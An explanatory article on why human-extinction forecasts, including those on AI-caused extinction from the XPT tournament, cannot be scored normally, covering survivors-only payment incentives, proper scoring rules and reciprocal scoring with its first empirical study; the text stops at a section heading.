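# Extinction Questions That Cannot Be Scored, and How They Affect Paid Forecasters

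## Why can't an extinction forecast be scored like other forecasts?

In a forecasting tournament, people state probabilities for future events, and once the outcomes are known, the organisers reward the most accurate forecasters with money or recognition. This works well for questions that resolve within a year or two, but poorly for human extinction, because nobody can wait for that outcome and then award prizes.

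The largest attempt to collect extinction forecasts anyway was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. It was run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get good predictions from people. The 169 participants were either superforecasters, who had top records in earlier tournaments on short-run, checkable questions, or domain experts, whom the institute recruited for specialist knowledge of a risk such as AI or pandemics. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. These medians come from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts.

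In an ordinary tournament, a gap like that is settled when the event happens or the deadline passes, and the better forecasters win the money. If AI wipes out humanity before 2100, the experts' 3% will have been the better forecast, but nobody will be left to pay them or be paid. If humanity survives, the lower number will look better, but few if any of the participants will be alive to find out. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discussed his readers' worry that people used to competing for money, praise and trophies might drift toward low numbers because they can't receive any of these if the world ends. He doubted that this explains the result. If it did, the 0.38% would be partly an incentive artifact, meaning a shift in reported probabilities that comes from how forecasters earn rewards rather than from what they believe.

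The wording of the questions matters to this worry. The XPT defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000. Alexander notes that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would count as a catastrophe. Extinction in the XPT's sense could leave a few thousand people alive on remote islands. But with a world population of eight billion, fewer than one person in 1.6 million would be left, so a forecaster would be very unlikely to survive to be paid.

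### How an ordinary forecast earns its score

The organisers publish a question with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. Each forecaster states a probability and can usually revise it as news comes in. At the deadline the organisers resolve the question by recording a 1 if the event happened and a 0 if it did not. They then use a formula to score each forecast against that outcome.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a well-known tournament of this kind in the early 2010s, with questions on matters such as leadership turnover in Russia and Zimbabwe. Superforecasters earned their reputations in contests like this one. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes winning as moving probabilities toward 0 for things that do not happen and toward 1 for things that do, faster than everyone else, without getting too close to the wrong end. The best combined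 forecast from the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

Some scoring formulas reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Tournaments therefore use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The two common rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so closer to zero is better.

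Suppose a forecaster says there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. The Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is ln 0.8, or about −0.22, if it rains and ln 0.2, or about −1.61, if it stays dry. Now suppose the forecaster believes 80% but is considering reporting a different probability. The table gives the Brier scores for three possible reports and the average score the forecaster should expect from each.

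| Stated chance of rain | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if dry | Expected score, believing 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Whatever probability a forecaster believes, reporting a higher or lower one worsens their expected score. If the forecaster believes p and reports q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Lower Brier scores are better, and only the first term depends on the report, so the best report is q = p. The logarithmic score has the same property, since its expected value, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is highest when q = p.

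The Brier and logarithmic rules treat extreme forecasts differently. A forecaster who says 0% and sees the event happen gets a finite Brier score of 1, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no run of later successes can offset. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of XPT data on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists between five and eight answers of exactly zero from superforecasters on each of four extinction questions. Those forecasters would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity if extinction happened and someone were left to calculate it.

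*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Niklas Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding beliefs that nobody can check. According to the review, truth-telling is the dominant strategy only for risk-neutral forecasters, who care about the average payoff and not its spread. Lehmann also notes that the reward need not be certain. If the organisers will check a forecast only with some small probability, every expected score shrinks by the same factor, and the honest report is still the best one. In Lehmann's example, researchers can ask forecasters which of ten published studies would replicate, and give them an incentive to answer honestly, even if the researchers will only ever repeat one.

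The shrinking has to be by the *same* factor whatever the outcome. Extinction breaks this condition.

### Late, counterfactual and survivors-only questions

A question is unscorable if its answer can never be used to reward the people who forecast it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of useful extinction forecasts. They attribute this to slow feedback on accuracy and a lack of good stand-ins for long-run outcomes. Slow feedback is only part of the problem, and a question can become unscorable in three different ways.

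Some questions resolve too late for the forecaster to be scored. A participant who was 30 during the XPT would be 108 in 2100. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. That question will have a definite answer, but no present forecaster will live to see it.

Counterfactual questions never resolve. Karger, Monrad and their co-authors wanted to know how much various US government policies would change deaths from COVID-19. The country either imposes a mask mandate at a given moment or it doesn't, and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Organisers could ask for one forecast of deaths with a mandate and another without, and score the one whose condition comes true, but the difference between the two forecasts is not the effect of the mandate, which is what the policy-maker wanted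 to know. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still correctly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

For some questions, the event itself would destroy the reward. The forecaster receives a survivors-only payment, which has value only if the catastrophe does not happen. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who wants to know the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and offers to pay an employee for accuracy when the quarter ends. The employee gets paid only if the firm survives, and in that case a forecast of zero looks best, so the employee has an incentive to forecast zero regardless of the true risk. His second example is a policy-maker who asks experts about a pandemic that could cause a major catastrophe. The prospect of a reward afterwards would do little to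 motivate the experts.

Lehmann sorts unverifiable questions by who gets to see the truth and when, and ends up with four classes. Three of them are:

- Facts that only the person answering can ever observe. He puts side effects in a drug trial here, along with causal effects and long-term forecasts.
- Ordinary short-term forecasts, where the truth arrives in time and a proper score does its job.
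- Past events that the person answering saw and the person asking did not, such as a crime.

His scheme puts late and counterfactual questions in one class, and the remaining class contains only survivors-only questions. Grouping late and counterfactual questions seems right for incentives, but only the late ones can eventually be checked. Anyone alive in 2101 will be able to look up who was right about 2100.

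The separate class matters because a late or counterfactual question removes the incentive. Lehmann points out that working out one's own belief takes effort, and that a person who gets nothing for that effort has no selfish reason to make it. The likely result is a careless answer, but the missing reward doesn't push that answer higher or lower.

Paying forecasters only if humanity survives gives them an incentive to report a 0% risk of extinction. If organisers toss a coin each day and pay a rain forecaster only on heads, every expected payment halves, but someone who believes the chance of rain is 80% still does best by reporting 80%. If they pay only on dry days, the forecaster does best by reporting 0% every day, even when rain looks likely, because 0% is the ideal forecast for a dry day. An extinction question creates the same incentive because forecasters can be paid only if extinction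 doesn't happen.

Bankruptcy is the easier of Lehmann's two cases to solve, because the manager could give the employee's bonus to a bank before the quarter starts, and the bank would pay it out whether or not the firm survived. After human extinction, there would be no bank to pay and no employee to collect. The XPT's catastrophe questions fall between these cases, since an event that kills 10% of people would leave most forecasters alive and able to receive money, though they might care less about it.

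The XPT asked about AI extinction by 2030 and 2050 as well as 2100, and this helps to separate the two defects that the headline question has at once. The 2030 version is not late in any serious sense. Nearly every participant can expect to be alive and reachable on the deadline if the answer is no. Its only defect is that the other answer comes with no one to pay. The 2100 version has that defect too, and on top of it even the survivors' reward comes too late for most people who answered. (For dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.)

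None of this proves that any XPT participant deliberately skewed a forecast. Lehmann's model assumes that respondents care only about the reward, and people who spend months of evenings debating extinction presumably have other motives too.

### Even survival would settle very little

Suppose humanity survives and an institution in 2101 scores the two medians, paying $1,000 times one minus the Brier score. The superforecaster median of 0.38% would earn $999.99 and the expert median of 3% would earn $999.10. As Alexander argued, survival in one timeline would provide hardly any evidence about which number was right. Survival is 99.62% likely on one forecast and 97% likely on the other, so observing it favours the lower extinction estimate by a factor of about 1.03.

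He concluded that tuning an answer for so small a gain is not worth anyone's while. That is a fair reply where money is proportional to the score, but it is weaker for prizes that go to the top of a ranking, where a tiny difference in score can decide who wins. If 89 cents is too little to make a forecaster adjust a forecast to gain score, it is also too little to make one work hard on the difference between 0.38% and 3%. The large difference in payment arises only if extinction happens. Under the same formula, the expert would then earn $59.10 and the superforecaster $7.59, but nobody could pay them.

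A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, so ordinary tournaments ask hundreds of questions. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 3% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, about three should happen. If the forecaster gives each a 0.38% chance, none or one should happen. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way because there is no comparable series of extinction questions to score.

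Forecasters' accuracy on questions that can be scored has not shown whose extinction forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

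## What should a forecaster report if only survivors are paid?

When organisers can pay only survivors, the incentive to report a 0% risk of extinction follows from the scoring formula itself. Suppose the organisers promise $100 times one minus the Brier score. Call the forecaster's true belief q and the stated probability p. The forecaster would earn 100(1 − (1 − p)²) dollars if extinction happened and 100(1 − p²) dollars if it didn't. If the money were worth the same either way, the expected reward would be

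q × 100(1 − (1 − p)²) + (1 − q) × 100(1 − p²),

which is highest at p = q, as with any proper scoring rule. But extinction makes the first payment worthless, so only the second part counts:

(1 − q) × 100(1 − p²).

Raising p above zero can only reduce the expected payment, so the best report is p = 0. The forecaster's belief q affects how much they expect to earn, but not which report is best. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely expects only $10 from reporting zero, and even less from any other report.

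The logarithmic score also favors reporting 0%, because the only term that remains, (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is highest at p = 0. The penalty of minus infinity for a wrong 0% is never imposed, since it applies only if humanity goes extinct.

If only survivors are paid, changing the payment formula can't give forecasters a reason to report their true beliefs. Suppose a forecaster who reports p receives g(p) if they survive and nothing otherwise. If they believe the probability of extinction is q, their expected payment is (1 − q)g(p), so the best report is whichever p makes g largest, whether they believe q is 0.01% or 50%. If forecasters care only about the reward, their reports therefore give no information about their beliefs. Organisers have to pay before the outcome, as in some bets on extinction, or pay for something other than the outcome.

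A commenter on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, wrote that the best strategy on its extinction question was to give the lowest possible probability, because forecasters would collect the points if humanity survived and otherwise "no one will be interested in the outcome". The commenter said this was partly a joke, but someone who quoted it in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *some global catastrophic risk estimates* thought that some forecasters took such comments seriously. Most don't seem to have followed the advice. The community forecast is 1% on *human extinction by 2100*, a Metaculus question posed by jzima (2017).

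### When the reward keeps part of its value

Some catastrophes would leave most forecasters alive to spend their winnings, and some people care about being accurate whether or not anyone pays them. Let w be the value of a reward in the bad outcome, as a fraction of its normal value. An ordinary question has w = 1, and a pure survivors-only payment has w = 0. Write S(p, yes) and S(p, no) for the scores that a report of p earns in each outcome, with higher scores being better. The forecaster then maximises

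wq × S(p, yes) + (1 − q) × S(p, no).

The weights wq and 1 − q don't add up to one, but dividing both by their sum corrects that without changing which p is best. The result is the ordinary expected score of a person who believes that the probability is wq / (wq + 1 − q). Under a strictly proper rule, where the honest report is the only best one, that person should report that belief. So the best report is

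p* = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

The same result is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The forecaster should multiply their true odds by w and report the product. The table gives the best report for three beliefs.

| Value of the reward in the bad outcome (w) | Belief 3% | Belief 10% | Belief 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8% | 18% | 67% |
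| 1 | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 0.123 | 0.38% | 1.3% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The value of w can be above one. If a famine would make someone poor, they might value a dollar more after it than before, and would then do best to overstate the risk.

This formula is the yes-or-no case of a result about forecasts of any quantity. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, credit Gneiting and Ranjan with showing that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The best report is then the forecaster's actual belief times the weight, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

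Lerch and colleagues worried that the public tends to judge forecasters after a disaster, which rewards those who always predict one. They simulated 10,000 observations and compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the information with an "extremist" who always guessed 2.5 units higher. Over all observations, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67). On the highest 5% of observations, the extremist's error was smaller (1.61 against 2.12). A survivors-only reward has the opposite flaw, since it judges forecasters only when the disaster hasn't happened.

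They also describe weighted scores that remain proper, but these don't help with extinction. The conditional likelihood score counts only the outcomes of interest and divides each stated probability by the total probability the forecaster gave to those outcomes. If survival is the only outcome that counts, the score divides 1 − p by itself, so every report earns the same score. This removes the forecaster's incentive to report zero but gives them no reason to report any other probability.

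### How large a discount would turn 3% into 0.38%?

The XPT's expert median of 3% corresponds to odds of about 0.0309. The superforecaster median of 0.38% corresponds to odds of about 0.0038, roughly 12% of the expert odds. So a superforecaster who privately agreed with the median expert, but valued a reward after extinction at about 12% of its normal value, would do best to report 0.38%.

That is how strong the discount would have to be, but it isn't evidence that any superforecaster applied one. The discount would also have to be much stronger among superforecasters than among experts, because using the same w for both groups would multiply their odds by the same number and leave the ratio between them unchanged.

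Forecasters can't use prize money if they are dead, so a w of 0.12 would have to come from some other motive. Suppose a forecaster gives weight h to being accurate whatever happens and weight m to a prize that only survivors can collect. Accuracy then counts for h if extinction happens and for h + m if it doesn't, so w = h / (h + m). For w to be 0.12, the prize has to matter about seven times as much as accuracy for its own sake. That seems high for someone who volunteers to spend months on extinction forecasts, though prizes can include status as well as money.

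Organisers can't work out w from the forecasts. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She values money more if he recovers, because she can spend it with him. Suppose she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think his recovery is 90% likely. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her after he recovers, she must think his recovery is about 82% likely. Her indifference fits both beliefs. Similarly, a forecast of 0.38% fits a belief of 0.38% with w = 1, a belief of 3% with w = 0.12, and a belief of 28% with w = 0.01.

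*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) discusses a "no-stakes condition", under which an expert has nothing to gain or lose from the event except the payment for forecasting it. Risk aversion can distort reports even under this condition, but the distortion disappears as the payments approach zero. Small payments do not guarantee this when the expert has other stakes in the event, as everybody does in extinction.

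### Payment that is merely unlikely

Honest reporting is still optimal when the chance of payment is small, as long as that chance is the same in every outcome, as in Lehmann's example of the ten published studies. In the discount formula, w is the relative value of the reward in the two outcomes, so a 1% chance of payment in both still gives w = 1.

Delay alone also leaves w at one. For a participant with a 5% chance of living until 2100, the bias comes from the difference between a 5% chance of collecting if humanity survives and no chance if it doesn't.

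A difference in the chance of payment distorts reports even when everyone survives. Suppose the organisers of a pandemic tournament have a 90% chance of scoring the forecasts after a quiet decade, but only a 45% chance after a catastrophe that disrupts their work. Then w = 0.5, and a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% should report 5.3%.

### How much money is at stake?

If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 0.38% earns about 9 cents more on a $100 stake than one who said 3%. If the organisers could pay in every outcome, a forecaster who believed 3% would expect to earn only about 7 cents less by reporting 0.38%, because the expected loss is (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, of the stake.

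| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from saying 0.38% instead of 3%, if humanity survives | 0.0009 | 0.027 |
| Expected loss from saying 0.38% when believing 3%, if all outcomes pay | 0.0007 | 0.036 |

The two scores have different units, so the columns aren't directly comparable. To compare them in dollars, suppose the organisers refuse any report below 0.01% and set the stakes so that the worst possible forecast loses $100 under either rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the surviving forecaster then gains about 29 cents by reporting 0.38% instead of 3%, and the honest forecaster's expected advantage is about 39 cents if forecasters are paid whatever the outcome.

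Organisers using the Brier score would have to stake about $73,000 on a single question to turn the honest forecaster's 7 cents into $50, which might pay for a few hours of reading. Under the logarithmic rule with the same 0.01% floor, they would have to stake about $13,000. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes more generally that proper rules can differ greatly in the gains they offer, which matters when forecasters have to do costly research.

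Platforms that compare forecasters with the crowd have a related problem. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, imagine that the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and one forecaster knows it won't happen. A forecast of 0% would beat the crowd by 0.00125 on the scale they use. They observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by more than 0.05 on average, so one who wants to protect that average should skip the question, even when certain of the answer.

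Sempere and Lawsen also argue that prizes for the top few places encourage forecasters to distort their probabilities.

### Brier or logarithmic scoring for rare events

Under the Brier rule, the expected loss from a wrong forecast is the square of the error. A forecaster who believes 30% but reports 3.8% expects to lose $6.86 on a $100 stake. If both probabilities are ten times smaller, at 3% and 0.38%, the expected loss falls a hundredfold, to 7 cents. Under the logarithmic rule, it falls only about elevenfold, from 0.40 to 0.036. The logarithmic rule therefore gives forecasters some reason to care whether a risk is 3% or 0.38%, even at very low probabilities.

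In their 2022 proposal for existential-risk tournaments, Karger and colleagues prefer logarithmic scoring, partly because it is more sensitive to differences in accuracy at low probabilities. If one forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores differ by less than 0.002, but their logarithmic scores differ by 2.3. Karger and colleagues also think the logarithmic rule's unlimited penalty for giving 0% to an event that happens suits the mistakes that matter most in this field.

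Karger and colleagues propose two other changes because researchers have found that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and may ignore them otherwise. The first would let forecasters choose their own cut-off points, for example by stating how low deaths would have to be for the chance of that outcome to fall below 0.1%. The second would ask forecasters to draw diagrams that break an unlikely chain of events into steps, each with a probability that is easier to think about.

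Organisers' choice of scoring rule can affect who appears to be a good forecaster. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers applied a wide family of strictly proper rules to forecasts of world events and found that conclusions varied greatly from one rule to another. Metaculus bases all its scores on the logarithmic score, according to its *Scores FAQ*. *Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that this score punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence, so forecasters may be tempted to be too cautious, which for a rare event means reporting a probability further from zero.

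These advantages depend on someone collecting or paying when the event happens. If AI causes extinction, a forecaster who said 3% gets a logarithmic score of −3.51 and one who said 0.38% gets −5.57. That difference is the only reason for a forecaster who believes 3% not to report a lower number, and paying only survivors removes it. If there is no extinction, the lower number still scores 0.027 higher. With the stakes matched as above, switching from Brier to logarithmic scoring would raise the reward for understating the risk from 9 cents to 29 cents. Logarithmic scoring is therefore better for rare events whose outcomes everyone can see, but slightly worse for extinction.

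### Should underestimates cost more than overestimates?

Some scholars want scoring rules to penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because they think underestimating is a much worse mistake. Karger and colleagues side with opponents of this idea, who say adopting an improper rule would damage the field's scientific credibility.

The simplest version of the proposal would multiply a forecaster's score by w if the event happens, which is the discount formula with w above one. If w is 8, a forecaster who believes the risk is 0.38% does best to report 3%. Anyone who knows w could work backwards from the reports to the beliefs, but only if every forecaster responded exactly as the formula predicts. Karger and colleagues expect the change to confuse and exasperate forecasters. If some of them inflated their numbers and others didn't, nobody could tell what the median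 meant.

Their main objection is that tournaments should give policy-makers unbiased forecasts and let them decide afterwards how much worse it is to miss a real risk than to prepare for a false one. If policy-makers ignore any risk below 1%, Karger and colleagues would rather educate them than raise the forecasts. Leaving the weighing to policy-makers also avoids counting the same concern twice. If a rule has already shifted the forecasts by a factor of eight, a policy-maker who gives missed risks eight times as much weight would end up weighting them by about 64 without knowing it.

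Karger and colleagues also predict that people who see existential threats as imminent will be the most willing to overestimate the risks, deny that they are doing so strategically, and support skewed scoring rules. They call these predictions testable, but the one about denial would be hard to test, because people who sincerely hold high estimates would also deny exaggerating.

When only survivors are paid, asymmetric scoring could serve a different purpose, cancelling out a forecaster's discount. If a dollar is worth half as much after a catastrophe, organisers could pay double in that outcome, which would bring w back to one and make honest reporting the best strategy again. This might roughly work for the XPT's catastrophe questions, since most forecasters would survive an event that killed 10% of humanity. But the organisers would need to know each forecaster's w, and they can't infer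 it from the forecasts. Paying more can't work for extinction, because a payment of any size would then be worthless.

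## How does reciprocal scoring reward a forecast that cannot be checked?

Organisers can't pay anyone after an extinction, but reciprocal scoring lets them pay forecasters long before the deadline by scoring them against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Each participant tries to predict the median forecast of a separate group, and earns more the closer they get. The organisers can pay within days, since they only have to wait for the other group to finish.

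Reciprocal scoring rewards intersubjective accuracy, meaning how well a person predicts other participants' forecasts. It is a form of peer prediction, a family of schemes that score a report against other people's reports when the truth isn't available. Karger and colleagues proposed it in 2021. Unlike most designers of such schemes, they select the peers, recruiting people with strong records on checkable questions. They reason that the best way to guess what good forecasters will say is to work out the right answer.

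### How the payment works

The organisers divide the forecasters into two groups that have no contact with each other. Members of a group can share evidence and argue, but each submits their own forecast. The organisers then pay each member according to the squared distance between that person's forecast and the other group's median. If the other group's median for deaths in a pandemic is 300,000, a forecaster who said 200,000 loses four times as much as one who said 250,000. Lehmann describes a version that scores the group's median instead of each member's forecast. That would weaken the incentive, because one person in a group of 50 can hardly move its median.

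Call the forecaster's report f and the other group's median m. The forecaster doesn't know m, so the expected penalty is

(f − E[m])² + Var(m),

where E[m] is the forecaster's average expectation of m and Var(m) is their uncertainty about it. Only the first term depends on the report, so the best report is E[m]. Someone who thinks the other group's median for extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 3% should report 2%.

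Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for how closely they predict another group's median forecast. They receive the money before anyone knows whether humanity will reach 2100, so w is one in the discount formula and the incentive to report zero disappears. But this payment produces honest forecasts only when forecasters expect the other group's median to match their own best estimate.

On the XPT questions that have since resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. A forecaster might therefore reasonably treat the other group's median as a better estimate than their own first guess.

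Karger and colleagues (2022) propose "shadowing" every long-run question. Organisers would ask forecasters to predict both the event and another team's median forecast, and would score the second prediction immediately. Karger and colleagues expect shadowed forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones as the deadline moves further away, because people are more careful when they will soon be scored. This is a hypothesis, and they say that nobody yet knows how fast the accuracy will fade.

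Reciprocal scoring doesn't raise the stakes on tiny probabilities, because it penalises the squared error just as the Brier score does.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, to examine whether people would put in the effort to forecast well. An organiser asks them how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can submit 0 with hardly any effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. None of them knows the others' strategies, and the organiser doesn't know that 500 million is the best estimate. If all three forecasts match, each forecaster wins a large prize. Otherwise, nobody wins anything.

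A set of forecasts is an equilibrium if no forecaster can do better by changing only their own. If all three submit 500 million, anyone who switches alone loses the prize. The same is true if all three submit 100 million or 0. The prize rewards them for agreeing, whether or not they agree on the careful answer, and agreeing on 0 takes the least work.

Karger and colleagues remove the lazy equilibria with two assumptions. Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always works hard, though they needn't know it is Anna. Everyone also believes that people who work hard will arrive at the same answer. A forecast of 0 or 100 million can then never produce a three-way match, so 500 million is the only forecast that can win. They say the argument works just as well with a million forecasters.

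Their conclusion is a little too strong. If Bob expects Charlie to submit 0 while Anna submits 500 million, the three forecasts can't match whatever Bob does, so he has no reason to do the modelling. Charlie may think the same about Bob. They can win only if both submit 500 million, but each has to trust the other to see that.

A bigger problem is that Karger and colleagues don't propose this prize for real tournaments. One stubborn forecaster spoils any lazy agreement when everyone has to match, but has little effect when forecasts are scored against a median. Suppose there are two groups of 50, and Anna submits 500 million while the other 99 forecasters submit 0. Both medians are 0, so the 99 lazy forecasters score perfectly and only Anna loses money.

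If the scoring used averages instead of medians, one honest forecaster could move both groups. Her forecast would raise her group's average to 10 million, which would give the other group a reason to move up to 10 million, and then the rest of her own group a reason to follow. The process would stop only when everyone reached 500 million. Karger and colleagues chose the median so that a few outliers couldn't distort their results, but their game relies on an honest outlier. With a median, forecasters have to believe that most of the other group will work hard.

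Some evidence suggests that lazy agreement is a danger. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers repeatedly played a very simple peer-prediction game. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid better than true ones, while people paid a flat fee reported more truthfully. A one-off tournament on pandemics differs from this game because forecasters don't have many rounds in which to learn from each other, and honest answers take effort.

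To discourage laziness, Karger and colleagues would require regular contributions to team debates and hold contests for the best written rationale. To stop friends on opposite teams from agreeing on a number, they would keep team membership anonymous and use more than two teams. They also worry that forecasters might rely on stereotypes. If one team thinks the other is full of China hawks obsessed with biological war, its members might copy the answers they imagine the hawks would give instead of studying the question. To prevent this, Karger and colleagues propose recruiting superforecasters, who care about their track records and whose political views other people can't easily guess.

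### The formal model

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model, adapted from work by the economists Myatt and Wallace. The organiser wants the best possible forecast of an unknown number θ, such as the world's population in 2030. Each forecaster chooses a level of effort e, pays a cost C(e), and receives a signal θᵢ. The signal comes from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1/e, so it is right on average, and more effort brings it closer to the truth. The forecaster then submits a forecast f, and their utility is

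U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

The first term is the loss from missing the truth, and α is how much the forecaster cares about being right even though nobody will check. The second term is the organiser's prize for being close to f̄, the average of everyone's forecasts, and π is the size of that prize. The model uses the average, although the studies used the median. The third term is the cost of the work.

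The forecaster doesn't know θ or f̄ and has to estimate both from their own signal. Write E[θ | θᵢ] and E[f̄ | θᵢ] for those estimates. Setting the derivative of expected utility to zero gives

α(f − E[θ | θᵢ]) + π(f − E[f̄ | θᵢ]) = 0,

and so the best report is

f = (α × E[θ | θᵢ] + π × E[f̄ | θᵢ]) / (α + π).

The 2021 paper by Karger and colleagues leaves out the denominator, α + π, which the 2022 version includes. Without it, a forecaster who cares equally about the truth and the prize (α = π = 1), and who expects both the truth and the average forecast to be 100 million, would report 200 million. With it, the report is a weighted average of the forecaster's own belief and the average they expect from others. A forecaster who believes 500 million, expects an average of 300 million, and cares about the prize four times as much as about the truth should report 340 million.

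This weighted average is an honest report only if both of the model's main assumptions hold. The first is that every value of θ seems equally likely to forecasters before they see a signal, so each forecaster's best estimate of θ is their own signal, θᵢ. The second is that the signals are unbiased and independent, so in a very large crowd the errors cancel. If everyone else reports their signal, the average forecast will equal θ, and the forecaster's best estimate of that average is also θᵢ. Both terms in the weighted average are then θᵢ, so the forecaster reports θᵢ whatever the weights.

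Honesty is then the best reply to honesty, but something still has to rule out shared dishonesty. Suppose everyone else adds the same amount c to their signal. The forecaster expects the average to be θᵢ + c and does best to report

θᵢ + c × π / (α + π).

If α is above zero, this adds less than c, so each person wants to distort their forecast by less than the others do, and the only stable value of c is zero. If α is zero, any value of c is stable, and a group that understated every death toll by the same amount would earn as much as an honest one. The money gives forecasters a reason to work, but only their own concern for the truth keeps their forecasts tied to reality, and its effect can be weak. If π is 99 times α, a forecaster who expects everyone else to be 10 million too low does best by going 9.9 million too low.

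The prize increases effort. When everyone reports honestly, a forecaster's expected loss from errors is (α + π)/e. If each unit of effort costs the same, the best level of effort is proportional to the square root of α + π. Compared with no prize, a prize with π = 3α would therefore double the effort and halve the variance of each forecaster's error.

These assumptions fit extinction questions poorly. People who forecast AI risk read many of the same essays, so their errors won't cancel as independent errors would. They also have prior knowledge, and a forecaster with unusual private information may expect others to stay closer to the common view. A normally distributed signal can also fall below zero, so it poorly describes beliefs about a probability near 0%.

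### Study 1: ten questions about June 2021

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. On June 4 and 5, 2021, they surveyed 1,479 people online through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They excluded 195 for failing comprehension or attention checks, finishing in under 15 minutes, or giving logically impossible forecasts. The remaining 1,284 each earned $5.

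The participants forecast ten quantities for June 30. Five concerned COVID-19 cases, deaths and vaccinations in New York, India and the United States. The others were the price of oil, the S&P 500 stock index, the temperatures in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity they gave five percentiles, from the 5th (a figure with a 5% chance of being too high) to the 95th.

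The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told the Brier group that the five people whose forecasts came closest to the actual outcomes would win $100 each. They offered the reciprocal group the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a separate panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions. The unscored group entered a lottery for $100 prizes in which accuracy didn't matter.

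The main measure was the squared error of each person's 50th-percentile forecast, so lower is better. Karger and colleagues standardised it so that the unscored group had an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Even the unscored group's median is below zero, because a minority of very bad forecasts raised its average.

| Group | Participants | Median error, main measure | Median error, all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
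|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the reciprocal scoring group did about as well as the Brier scoring group (p = 0.40), and both beat the unscored group. The two scored groups also spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. On the secondary measure, which uses all five percentiles, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier scoring group (p = 0.03) but still beat the unscored group.

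Part of that deficit may come from the measure, which favours narrow ranges. It adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the true value, so an uncertain forecaster would score best by putting all five percentiles at the same number. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

The two methods may not be equally good, even though the p-value for the difference between them was 0.40. The group means, which very bad forecasts affect more than they affect medians, were −0.18 for Brier scoring, −0.12 for reciprocal scoring and zero for the unscored group (lower is better). The gap between the two scored groups has a standard error of about 0.07, so reciprocal scoring could be slightly better than Brier scoring, or it could lose the whole advantage that Brier scoring had over no scoring.

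### Did Study 1 test reciprocal scoring?

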